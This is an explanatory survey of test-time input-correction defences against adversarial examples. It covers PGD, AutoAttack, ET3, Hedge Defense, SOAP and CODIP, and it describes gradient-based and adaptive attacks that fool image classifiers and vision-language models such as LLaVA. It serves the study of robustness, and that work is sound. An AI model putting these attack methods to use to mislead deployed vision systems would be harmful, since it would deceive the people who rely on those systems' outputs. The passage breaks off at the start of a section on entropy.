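# Correcting inputs at test time as a defence against adversarial examples

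## Adversarial examples and the idea of correcting the input

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, converts the logits into probabilities, and outputs the most probable class. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that it mislabels, although the two look identical to a human.

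Input correction at test time is one family of defences against adversarial examples. The defender keeps the trained network's weights fixed and makes a limited change to each incoming picture before the network classifies it. If the correction works, it cancels the effect of the adversarial change. The fixed network is called the base classifier.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the perturbation that most increased a deep network's prediction error and found that hardly perceptible changes could fool the network. The same perturbation could also fool a second network that they had trained on a different part of the data. An attacker can therefore compute a perturbation on one system and use it against another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness,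 so depth alone does not explain it.

### Norms and budgets

Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly as class c. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) count an image z as an adversarial example for x if the highest logit at z belongs to a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε_a of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The distance ε_a, called the attack budget, limits how much the attack can change the image.

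Most papers measure that distance in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why budgets are often written as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

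*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's reference leaderboard, uses the usual perturbation budgets. These are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32 photographs, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. The budgets come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for any perturbation within the budget.

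The two norms allow different attacks. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change every number by that amount, producing a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can instead change a single number by half its range, which is far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and budget used to measure it.

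### How an attack works

The attacker usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the loss rises as that probability falls. The standard way to raise it within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to both attack and defence. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

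1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: wherever a value has left the permitted range, clip it back to the nearest permitted value.
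5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ),

where f is the network, L the loss, y the correct label and Π the projection. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; it is descent on the negative loss.) Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. From 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images, the final losses came out very close together. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to find much worse points than PGD finds.

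PGD can still miss adversarial examples, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and weak attacks can make it much too high.

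Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to tighten that bound. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and an attack that only queries the network, without using gradients. On more than 50 published models, it almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. It is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026).

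### What adversarial training leaves undone

An ordinary network has almost no robustness to adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that one such network has 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the training procedure attacks each image first and then teaches the network the right label for the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

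minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_a of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. Adversarially trained models have since become much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 of those on RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best ImageNet model reaches 78.80% and 62.12% at 4/255.

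Robust models are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related architecture, and the robust models trailed by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet, both under ℓ∞ budgets. Even the best CIFAR-10 model also loses about 18 points of accuracy under attack, on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. A correction that recovered some of these images without retraining would be useful.

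### The general form of a correction

A correction is an attack run in the opposite direction. Call the incoming picture x′, since it may or may not be the original. The defender picks a score J, which should be low for pictures that are safe to classify, and a correction budget ε_d. The corrected picture is

x̃ = the z that minimises J(z), subject to ‖z − x′‖ ≤ ε_d,

and the base classifier then labels x̃ in place of x′. Solving this takes the same machinery as PGD: compute the gradient of J, step downhill, project back into the ball around x′, repeat. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, even copy the attacker's settings, with 20 steps of size 4/255 and a correction budget equal to the attack budget.

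The attacker chooses a picture from a ball of radius ε_a around the original, and the defender searches a ball of radius ε_d around the picture it receives. If both balls use the same norm and ε_d is at least as large as ε_a, the defender's ball contains the original picture, which would be a good correction, but the defender has no way to recognise it.

One natural guess is to look for the most ordinary-looking picture nearby. The score J is then minus the probability of the picture. *PixelDefend* (2017) aimed to make small changes that move the image back towards the training distribution. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains the reasoning behind this: adversarial examples sit in regions where the training data have low probability, so the classifier faces inputs unlike those it learned from. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes the method as a search for the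 most probable picture nearby. A separate network that has learned the distribution of the training images supplies the probability.

The same idea can be described geometrically. Natural images occupy a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. An attack pushes an image off the sheet, and the correction should pull it back. Salvatore and colleagues found that natural CIFAR-10 images of a single class vary along roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. By one of those measures, the set of inputs that an ordinary network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence has about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072. Almost any direction an attacker takes therefore leads away from natural images, and the network can remain fully confident in its classification.

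This makes moving an input back toward the data a sensible aim, but Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold, and this correction doesn't help against those. The classifier's own outputs are also an unreliable measure of whether an input looks like the data, because an ordinary network confidently assigns classes to images that look like noise to a human.

### Why the defender has the harder problem

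The attacker knows the correct label y and changes the input to increase the loss for that label. The defender would like to decrease the same loss but doesn't know y. Using the network's own prediction in place of y doesn't help, because after a successful attack the prediction is wrong, and a correction that raises confidence in it pushes the image further into the wrong class.

The defender also doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the picture. Wu and colleagues conclude that the correction must run on every input and should barely change the ones that are already fine. So the score J must work without a label and leave clean pictures in their class. On attacked pictures, following its slope must raise the true class's logit relative to those of the other classes. It is not obvious that such a score exists for a given network.

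Candidates for J come from either the base classifier itself or an outside model. Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, take the first approach and lower the picture's energy, which they calculate from the logits. This needs no second model, but the score can only reflect what the classifier has already learned. Other defenders use an outside model, typically a generative one that has learned what images look like, to remove the perturbation. This is commonly called purification, though Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, use "input purification" for both approaches. If an ordinary network gains from an outside model, the extra information may have come from that model, whereas a gain from the classifier's own score needs another explanation.

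### Two kinds of attacker

The defender chooses a method for correcting pictures, the attacker changes a picture, and the defender then applies the method to it. How well the defence works depends greatly on whether the attacker knows the method.

A correction-unaware attacker runs PGD or AutoAttack on the base classifier alone, and the resulting adversarial example then goes through the correction. A correction-aware, or adaptive, attacker treats the correction and the classifier as one system and looks for an image that is still misclassified after correction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues assume a correction-aware attacker with full access to the parameters of the classifier and of any outside model.

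Correction-aware attacks are harder to carry out because the correction is an optimisation loop, and the attacker needs gradients through it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept defences with such a loop off RobustBench for the same reason. These defences often defeat the standard attacks without making the system much more robust, and no standard test existed for separating them from defences that do make it more robust.

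Attackers also differ in how much they know about a defence. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested random noise as a simple defence for LLaVA, a language model that takes images through a non-robust image encoder. Noise raised the model's performance under attack from close to zero to levels comparable with robust models. The gain held when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but not against an adaptive attacker with full access to the system. The paper therefore recommends noise only against attackers without that access.

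Even with the attacker fixed, the robust accuracy of a corrected system is hard to interpret, because it combines the effects of the correction and the base classifier. Wu and colleagues report 72.66% on CIFAR-10 for their correction against AutoAttack examples computed on the base classifier. That classifier was adversarially trained and scores 66.16% without the correction. When they put the same correction in front of an ordinary network, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 1.25%.

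## Lowering the energy the classifier assigns to an image

The energy, which the defender can compute without the true label, combines all of the classifier's logits into a single number:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit of class k and the sum runs over every class. The exponentials let the largest logit dominate the sum. A network with three classes and logits of 10, 2 and 1 gives an energy of −10.0005, which is almost exactly minus the top logit. The energy can fall below minus the top logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes, and log K is only 6.9 for a thousand classes. An image therefore has low energy when at least one class has a large logit, whichever class that is.

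### A classifier as a model of the data

The name comes from energy-based models, which describe a probability distribution by giving every possible input an energy:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Low energy means high probability. The constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For most energy functions on images, Z can't be computed because the sum has far too many terms.

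Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that any standard classifier already contains such a model. A classifier turns its logits into class probabilities with the softmax formula, p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)). They used the same logits to define a joint probability of an image and a label:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

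Summing p(x, y) over all labels gives p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z, and the formula at the start of the section gives the corresponding energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax formula, so the network classifies exactly as before.

They then trained a network for both tasks. The training objective combined the usual cross-entropy loss with a term that lowered the energy of real images and raised the energy of images sampled from the model. To draw a sample, they started from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly stepped down the energy gradient, adding a little random noise at each step. The network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of a similar design. Training regularly diverged, so they had to restart it with different settings.

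The same paper proposed a test-time correction. A few steps of the sampling procedure, starting from the incoming image, should move an improbable image to a probable one nearby and undo an attack. Grathwohl and colleagues tried 0, 1 and 10 steps against PGD attackers who could compute gradients through the sampling. Their network was more robust than an ordinary one even with no steps, and more steps made it more robust. At many attack budgets, it was still less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. However, unlike an ordinary classifier, the network had been trained partly to fit its energy to real images.

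### How far the energy measures probability

Z is the same for every image, so the difference between two images' energies determines the ratio of their probabilities under the model. An image whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. An image's energy alone doesn't give its probability.

A more serious problem is that training a network to classify doesn't determine its energy. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. Because g(x) cancels in the softmax formula, the class probabilities and the loss stay the same for every image, but the energy becomes E(x) − g(x). If g(x) is twice the original energy, the new energy is −E(x). The energy gradients of the two networks then point in opposite directions, so a correction that helps one network would move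 images in the wrong direction for the other.

Whether lowering the energy helps therefore depends on what training leaves in the logits beyond what classification requires. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training leaves something useful. The logit gradients of standard networks show recognisable structure, and the researchers hypothesise that the logits partly follow the true density of the images in each class. The gradients became more structured when they trained networks to follow that density more closely, and less structured when they weakened the match.

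Attacked images give a more direct test. Written in terms of energy, the cross-entropy loss for the true class y is

L(x, y) = −f_y(x) − E(x).

PGD raises this loss by lowering the true class's logit, the energy, or both. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. PGD examples had much lower energy than clean images, so the network's implicit model assigned them a higher probability. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label mostly raised the energy, and attacks that work on the differences between logits, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, hardly changed it. A defender therefore can't treat low energy as a sign that an image is clean, and lowering the energy of a PGD example on such a network continues part of what the attacker was doing.

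Even an accurate density would be an imperfect guide, because the most probable image may look nothing like a typical one. Suppose a model describes images as plain grey plus independent random noise in each pixel. The most probable image is plain grey, but a sample from the model would almost never be plain, because there are so many more noisy images. Grathwohl and colleagues raise this problem for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It is also a reason to stop a correction before minimising the energy fully.

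*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) describes adversarial training as searching near real images for images with high energy for their label, then training the network to lower that energy. This leaves the energy low and flat around real images. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues likewise found that the more robust a network is, the closer the energies of clean and attacked images tend to be. Mirza and colleagues say they designed their energy-based correction mainly for adversarially trained networks because of this connection.

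### The steps of ET3

That correction is called Energy-Guided Test-Time Transformation (ET3). Mirza and colleagues posted it in March 2026 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference. ET3 uses the energy as the score J and runs a very short optimisation.

1. Start at the incoming image x′.
2. Run the network and compute the energy from its logits.
3. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixel values.
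4. Move the image a step against that gradient, so that the energy falls.
5. If the image is now further than ε_d from x′ in the ℓ2 norm, pull it straight back to that distance.
6. Repeat from step 2 if another step is due. Most of the experiments use two steps in total.
7. Classify the resulting image with the same network.

In symbols, each step is

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − α ∇ₓE(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) ), with x⁽⁰⁾ = x′,

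where α sets the step size and Π is the projection in step 5. Unlike ℓ∞ PGD, ET3 uses the gradient itself and not only its signs, so pixels that affect the energy more also move more. It resembles the sampling procedure of Grathwohl and colleagues with the random noise taken out, and it works on a network that someone else has already trained.

### Why the correction needs no label

The gradient of the energy has a simple form. Differentiating E with respect to a single logit fₖ gives

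∂E/∂fₖ = −exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) = −pₖ,

which is minus the probability that the network currently gives class k. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓE(x) = −Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓfₖ(x).

ET3 moves against this gradient, so its step before projection is α Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓfₖ(x). Each logit gradient ∇ₓfₖ points in the direction that raises class k's logit fastest. The step adds these gradients, weighting each by the probability of its class. The formula doesn't use the true label, and the defender doesn't have to choose a class to favour.

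PGD uses the gradient of the loss, which by the formula above is Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓfₖ − ∇ₓf_y. This is the defender's direction minus the gradient of the true class's logit, which the defender can't add back without the label.

On a clean image that the network classifies confidently, nearly all the weight falls on the true class, so the step raises that class's logit and the label usually stays the same. As the predicted class's probability approaches one, the energy gradient approaches the full gradient of that class's logit, so the step doesn't shrink as it would with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that class, which goes to zero. ET3 therefore moves clean images too, and only the number of steps, their size and the correction budget limit how far.

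After a successful attack, the largest weight belongs to a wrong class. The true class can still gain on it, because the effect of a step also depends on the length of each class's gradient. Suppose two classes have logit gradients at right angles, and the wrong class has a probability of 0.8 and the true one 0.2. A small step raises each logit in proportion to the class's probability times the squared length of its gradient, so the true class gains on the wrong one if its gradient is more than twice as long. If the attack has pushed the wrong class's probability to 99.99%, the true class's gradient has to be about 100 times as long. Mirza and colleagues prove, for a two-class network that is linear near the image, that the corrected image is classified correctly if the true class has a large enough advantage in gradient length.

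ET3 can recover the true class even when that class doesn't have the second-highest logit. In one example from Mirza and colleagues, an attack makes an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier label a green mamba, a snake, as a zucchini. A third class has the second-highest logit, yet ET3 restores the correct label. In another example, an attacked picture of an Angora rabbit is labelled as a bluetick, a dog breed. Mirza and colleagues report that the correction makes the pinkish area around the rabbit's eye stand out more, and they take this as evidence that it strengthens the features of the true class. The pictures are hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works.

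### From classifiers to CLIP and LLaVA

ET3 also works with models that have no fixed list of classes. CLIP is a model trained on a large collection of images and matching texts. It has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, write this rule as

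ĉ = arg max over c of ⟨ v(x)/‖v(x)‖, u(t_c)/‖u(t_c)‖ ⟩,

where v is the image encoder, u the text encoder and t_c the text for class c. Mirza and colleagues use the similarity scores as logits and put them into the same energy formula. They write several texts for each class and average the vectors. The text vectors don't depend on the image, so a defender can compute them once in advance, and each correction step needs a gradient only through the image encoder. Wang and colleagues also include ET3 among the defences they compare on CLIP models without adversarial training.

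LLaVA uses CLIP as its image encoder, then converts CLIP's output into a form that its language model can use to answer questions or write captions. ET3 lowers the energy using only CLIP's image encoder and a list of labels, then gives LLaVA the corrected image in place of the original.

This relies on the correction carrying over from one use of the encoder to another. The energy is computed from CLIP's final image vector, whereas LLaVA uses features from the second-to-last layer. The correction also does not depend on the user's question, so an image receives the same change whether the user asks about an animal or the words on a sign. In one example from Mirza and colleagues, which uses LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, an attack makes the model call a cat a snake, and the correction restores "cat". In another, an attack makes the model call a yellow vehicle black, and the model still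 calls it black after the correction.

### Which labels go into the sum

An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of logits, so its energy is fully defined. With CLIP, the defender has to choose which labels to include, and the choice changes the energy and its gradient. Mirza and colleagues tried two lists. One contains only the benchmark's classes, such as ImageNet's thousand classes. The other contains about 21,000 labels from the full ImageNet collection, with the synonyms in each entry treated as one class. They use the longer list for LLaVA, which has no set of candidate answers.

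The long list reduces accuracy on clean images more. The table gives average clean accuracy over 14 datasets for four adversarially trained CLIP encoders. TeCoA and FARE are methods of adversarial training for CLIP, and the fractions are the ℓ∞ attack budgets used in training.

| Image encoder | No correction | ET3, benchmark's classes | ET3, about 21,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.42% | 61.25% | 58.33% |
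| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.69% | 56.09% | 54.71% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.57% | 67.42% | 63.57% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.85% | 62.24% | 58.59% |

The correction changes clean accuracy by less than half a point when it uses the benchmark's own classes, but lowers it by 1 to 4 points when it uses the long list. Against attackers who ignore the correction, robust accuracy with the long list is only 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than with the benchmark's own classes for three of the encoders, and 1.5 points lower for the fourth, FARE at 4/255.

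To find out why FARE loses so much accuracy, Mirza and colleagues tested it on clean, uncorrected images with all 21,000 labels available. It often labelled cats and dogs as "pet food". If "pet food" has the highest probability, its logit gradient gets the largest weight in the gradient formula, and the correction strengthens whatever features the encoder associates with pet food. The altered image is then more likely to get the wrong label when the benchmark's options are labels such as "cat" and "dog". On CIFAR-10, which includes both animals, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores 77.67% without correction, 80.58% with the benchmark's ten classes in the energy, and 66.23% with the long list.

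Mirza and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They expect a smaller loss in real use, where a system would typically choose from a large and varied set of labels. That would remove the mismatch between the labels used for correction and those used for the answer. The answers for these images would still be wrong, because FARE picks "pet food" for them before any correction. On these figures, the short list is the better choice when the defender knows the possible answers in advance.

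### Running time

The correction adds little to LLaVA's running time. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, the version with 7 billion parameters took an average of 593.9 milliseconds per sample without ET3, 607.3 milliseconds with one correction step (2.3% more), and 640.0 milliseconds with two (7.7% more). The increase is small because most of the computation happens in the language model, which ET3 doesn't use. In a plain image classifier, two steps multiply the running time several times over, because each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network before the final forward pass that classifies the image.

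One correction step may be enough for LLaVA. Mirza and colleagues tested a single-step version with the same correction budget and a larger step. Against attackers who ignored the correction, it scored 0.4 to 3.5 points higher than the two-step version on average across captions and questions, depending on the encoder. On clean images, the two versions scored within half a point of each other.

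## Other correction signals taken from the classifier or its features

ET3 uses the energy as its score, and several groups have tried other scores that also don't need the true label. Each score relies on an assumption about how an attack affects a network, and some of these assumptions contradict each other.

### Raising the loss of every class at once

Wu and colleagues call their correction Hedge Defense, after hedge funds, which invest in contradictory assets to limit their risk. Without the true label, the correction attacks all the classes together. Its score is

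J(z) = −Σₖ L(z, k), with L(z, k) = −log pₖ(z),

where pₖ(z) is the probability that the network gives class k. The correction starts at a random point within the correction budget around x′ and then takes PGD steps that raise the summed loss.

The probabilities add up to one, so no correction can lower them all. The summed loss is smallest when each of the K classes has probability 1/K, and it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It can be rewritten as

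Σₖ L(z, k) = K · KL(u ‖ p(z)) + K log K,

where u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Raising the loss of all classes therefore means moving the image away from a completely undecided prediction.

Wu and colleagues expect the true class to withstand this better than false classes do. Adversarial training keeps the true class's loss low all around each training image, so that loss should change slowly there, and nothing does the same for the false classes. They checked this on a network trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, by estimating how steeply each class's loss changes near the image. The false class usually had the steeper loss when the correction fixed a wrong label, and the true class usually did when the correction replaced a right label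 with a wrong one.

The gradient shows how the method differs from ET3. Since L(x, k) = −fₖ(x) − E(x), the direction that raises the summed loss is

K Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K) ∇ₓfₖ(x).

ET3 weights each logit gradient by pₖ, and Hedge Defense weights it by pₖ − 1/K before taking signs. If a ten-class network gives 0.6 to a wrong class, 0.3 to the true one and 0.0125 to each of the others, Hedge Defense's weights are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.0875. These weights always add up to zero, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the update. Hedge Defense's score depends only on the class probabilities, so it avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret's argument raises for the energy.

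With only two classes, however, the weights are equal and opposite, so a small step always favours the class already ahead, which after a successful attack is the wrong one. Wu and colleagues show the correction working in a two-class linear example, but there they lower the sum of the raw scores, without softmax. With more classes, the true class can gain indirectly. The correction pushes many unlikely classes down, and if the leading wrong class shares features with them, its logit may fall too. The random start and the size of the steps can also carry an image back over a very close boundary.

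### Strengthening the class already predicted

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a simpler correction. The network first classifies the incoming image and gets a label ŷ. The correction then looks for the change that makes the network most confident in that label:

γ = the ζ that minimises L(x′ + ζ, ŷ).

The method starts with a correction γ of zero, updates it with two signed gradient steps, and gives x′ + γ to the network. It sets no explicit limit on the size of the correction. In most of the experiments, each step is 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel value can change by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

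This correction pushes each image further into the region where it already lies, so the image keeps the label that the base classifier gave it, right or wrong. The correction therefore can't move the decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit. A label could change only by accident, for example if a large step overshoots into a third class. This seems rare, since clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.04 points across five adversarially trained networks.

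Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that whatever fools the base classifier also fools the system with the layer. They conclude that the base classifier's robust accuracy is a lower bound for the system's. By the same argument it is also an upper bound, so adding the layer doesn't change the true robust accuracy.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. With one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. If the layer preserves the classifier's predicted labels, the images that account for this gain still have adversarial examples, because AutoAttack found them when it attacked the base classifier alone. It must then have failed to find them when it attacked the complete system. The layer makes the search harder by raising the network's confidence before the attacker sees any output.

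Their theory also covers SimBA, an attack that tries one random direction at a time and keeps a change if it raises the loss. When the layer moves the image in the same direction that SimBA is testing, SimBA needs more queries if the layer's step is smaller than its own, and never succeeds if the layer's step is at least as large. This may help against an attacker who can only send images to a deployed system and read its answers, but an attacker with a copy of the base classifier can attack that copy directly.

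### Signals that need no class label

Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer both rely on class probabilities, which the attacker has manipulated. Self-supervised tasks provide a different signal, because the correct answer comes from the image itself. For example, a program can rotate an image by a known angle and train a network to predict that angle.

*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) introduces SOAP, a correction based on self-supervised tasks. The network has an encoder that turns an image into features, a classifier that uses the features to choose a label, and a second part that uses them for the self-supervised task. Training minimises the classification and self-supervised losses together, with random noise added to the images but no adversarial examples. At test time, SOAP corrects the image to lower only the self-supervised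 loss. On CIFAR images it takes five signed steps of 4/255, with a correction budget chosen separately for each image.

The method assumes that the two losses rise and fall together. An attack that shifts the features far enough to mislead the classifier should also disrupt the second task, and repairing the second task should then repair the classification. Shi and colleagues tried three tasks:

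- **Reconstruction.** A decoder rebuilds the image from its features, and the score is the squared distance between the image and the rebuilt version. They used this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They considered it unsuitable for CIFAR, because more realistic images are hard to reconstruct this way.
- **Rotation.** The network receives four copies of the image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and predicts the rotation of each. This works for photographs but not for digits, since a 6 upside down is a 9.
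- **Label consistency.** The network should give similar logits to two altered copies, or views, of the same image.

For label consistency, the score is

J(z) = ‖f(a₁(z)) − f(a₂(z))‖₂²,

where f gives the full list of logits and a₁ and a₂ make the two views. During correction, the first view is the image itself, so that every pixel receives a gradient, and the second is a flipped and cropped copy. The score measures only agreement. If an attacked image gets the same wrong logits in both views, the score is zero and the correction has nothing to work with. The method therefore depends on flipping and cropping to disturb the adversarial pattern more than they disturb the object in the picture.

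SOAP requires a network trained for both tasks. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, instead add a signal to a classifier that someone has already trained. They take the features just before the logits and pass them to a small network with two layers. Only this small network needs training, and it sees only clean images. It learns a contrastive task, which is to give similar vectors to views of the same image and different vectors to views of different images. The correction then lowers the contrastive loss of the incoming image:

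J(z) = −(average over i, j) log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ].

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors for two views of the image z, cos is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum over k also includes views of other images. The score is low only when the views of z resemble each other and differ from views of other images. SOAP's label consistency has only the first requirement.

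The views are random crops with random colour changes. Mao and colleagues left out blurring, a common choice in contrastive learning, because it made the corrections too smooth. Their procedure adds random noise to the image and then takes 40 gradient steps, projecting the image back after each one so that it moves at most twice as far as the attacker could move it.

Their evidence for the underlying assumption is that attacks on the classifier also raised the contrastive loss, which the attacker had not targeted, and that the correction lowered it again. They also compared the features of clean, attacked and corrected images when the correction restored the original class. On average, the corrected features were only about 10% closer to the clean ones than the attacked features were. A successful correction thus seems to leave most of the attack's effect on the features in place and to move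 the image just far enough to restore the label.

Mao and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that restoring the right answer to the self-supervised task raises an upper bound on classification accuracy, though this doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises. All the base classifiers in their experiments were adversarially trained, so the contrastive signal came from features that already had some robustness.

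### Trying every class in turn

Another way to deal with the missing label is to test every possible label. Blau, Ganz and colleagues introduced such a method, TETRA, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation* (2023). They renamed it CODIP in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025.

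1. Pick a class i and start with no change to the image, Tᵢ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of L(x′ + Tᵢ, i) + γ‖Tᵢ‖₂² with respect to Tᵢ.
3. Take a step of fixed length α against this gradient, and clip any pixel value that leaves the valid range.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there have been 30 steps.
5. Do the same for every other class, then return the class with the smallest ‖Tᵢ‖₂.

The first term of the objective pulls the image towards class i, and the second pulls it back towards the input image. The constant γ sets the balance between them and replaces a fixed correction budget. This method takes gradients from the network but chooses the label from the distances, unlike the other methods, which use the base classifier to label a corrected image.

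Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a horse. Blau and colleagues assume the picture still contains nearly everything that makes it a cat, so moving it towards "cat" should take only a small change, whereas moving it towards "horse" should require adding parts of a horse.

But the network already labels the picture as a horse. If it were completely confident in that label, the loss for "horse" would be close to zero, so the method would barely change the image and would return the wrong class. The method therefore works only if the network has been narrowly fooled and if greater confidence in a class requires visible features of that class.

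Researchers call the second property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the changes that raise a class's score look meaningful to people. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, explain that changing an image to maximise a class's score on an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the original. Earlier work had found that on an adversarially trained network, the result looks strikingly like the chosen class. They found the same resemblance with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its decisions over many noisy copies of the input. They suggest that the property may belong to robust classifiers in general.

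In one example from Blau and colleagues, the method moves a picture of a lorikeet, a small parrot, towards the class "toucan" on an adversarially trained network. The wing changes slightly and begins to look like a toucan's. On an ordinary network, an invisible pattern could have reached the same class, and the length of such a pattern is a poor guide to what the picture shows. When the same researchers tested the method on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 95.26% to 93.04%, while accuracy under four versions of AutoAttack rose from zero to only about 1%.

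Trying every class is slow. Blau and colleagues found that it took 144 times as long as running the classifier alone on one CIFAR-10 network, and 1,017 times as long on a CIFAR-100 network, which has ten times as many classes. Their faster version tests only the classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities. With ten candidates, it takes 123 times as long as the classifier alone on the CIFAR-100 network. The faster version also assumes that the true class is still among the candidates after an attack. For the 2023 version, they built an attack designed to push the true class off the list. On ImageNet with 20 candidates, the true class stayed on the list about 2.5 percentage points less often under this attack than under ordinary PGD.

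### Raising the entropy, then lowering it

The entropy of a prediction is

H(z) = −Σₖ pₖ(z) log pₖ(z).

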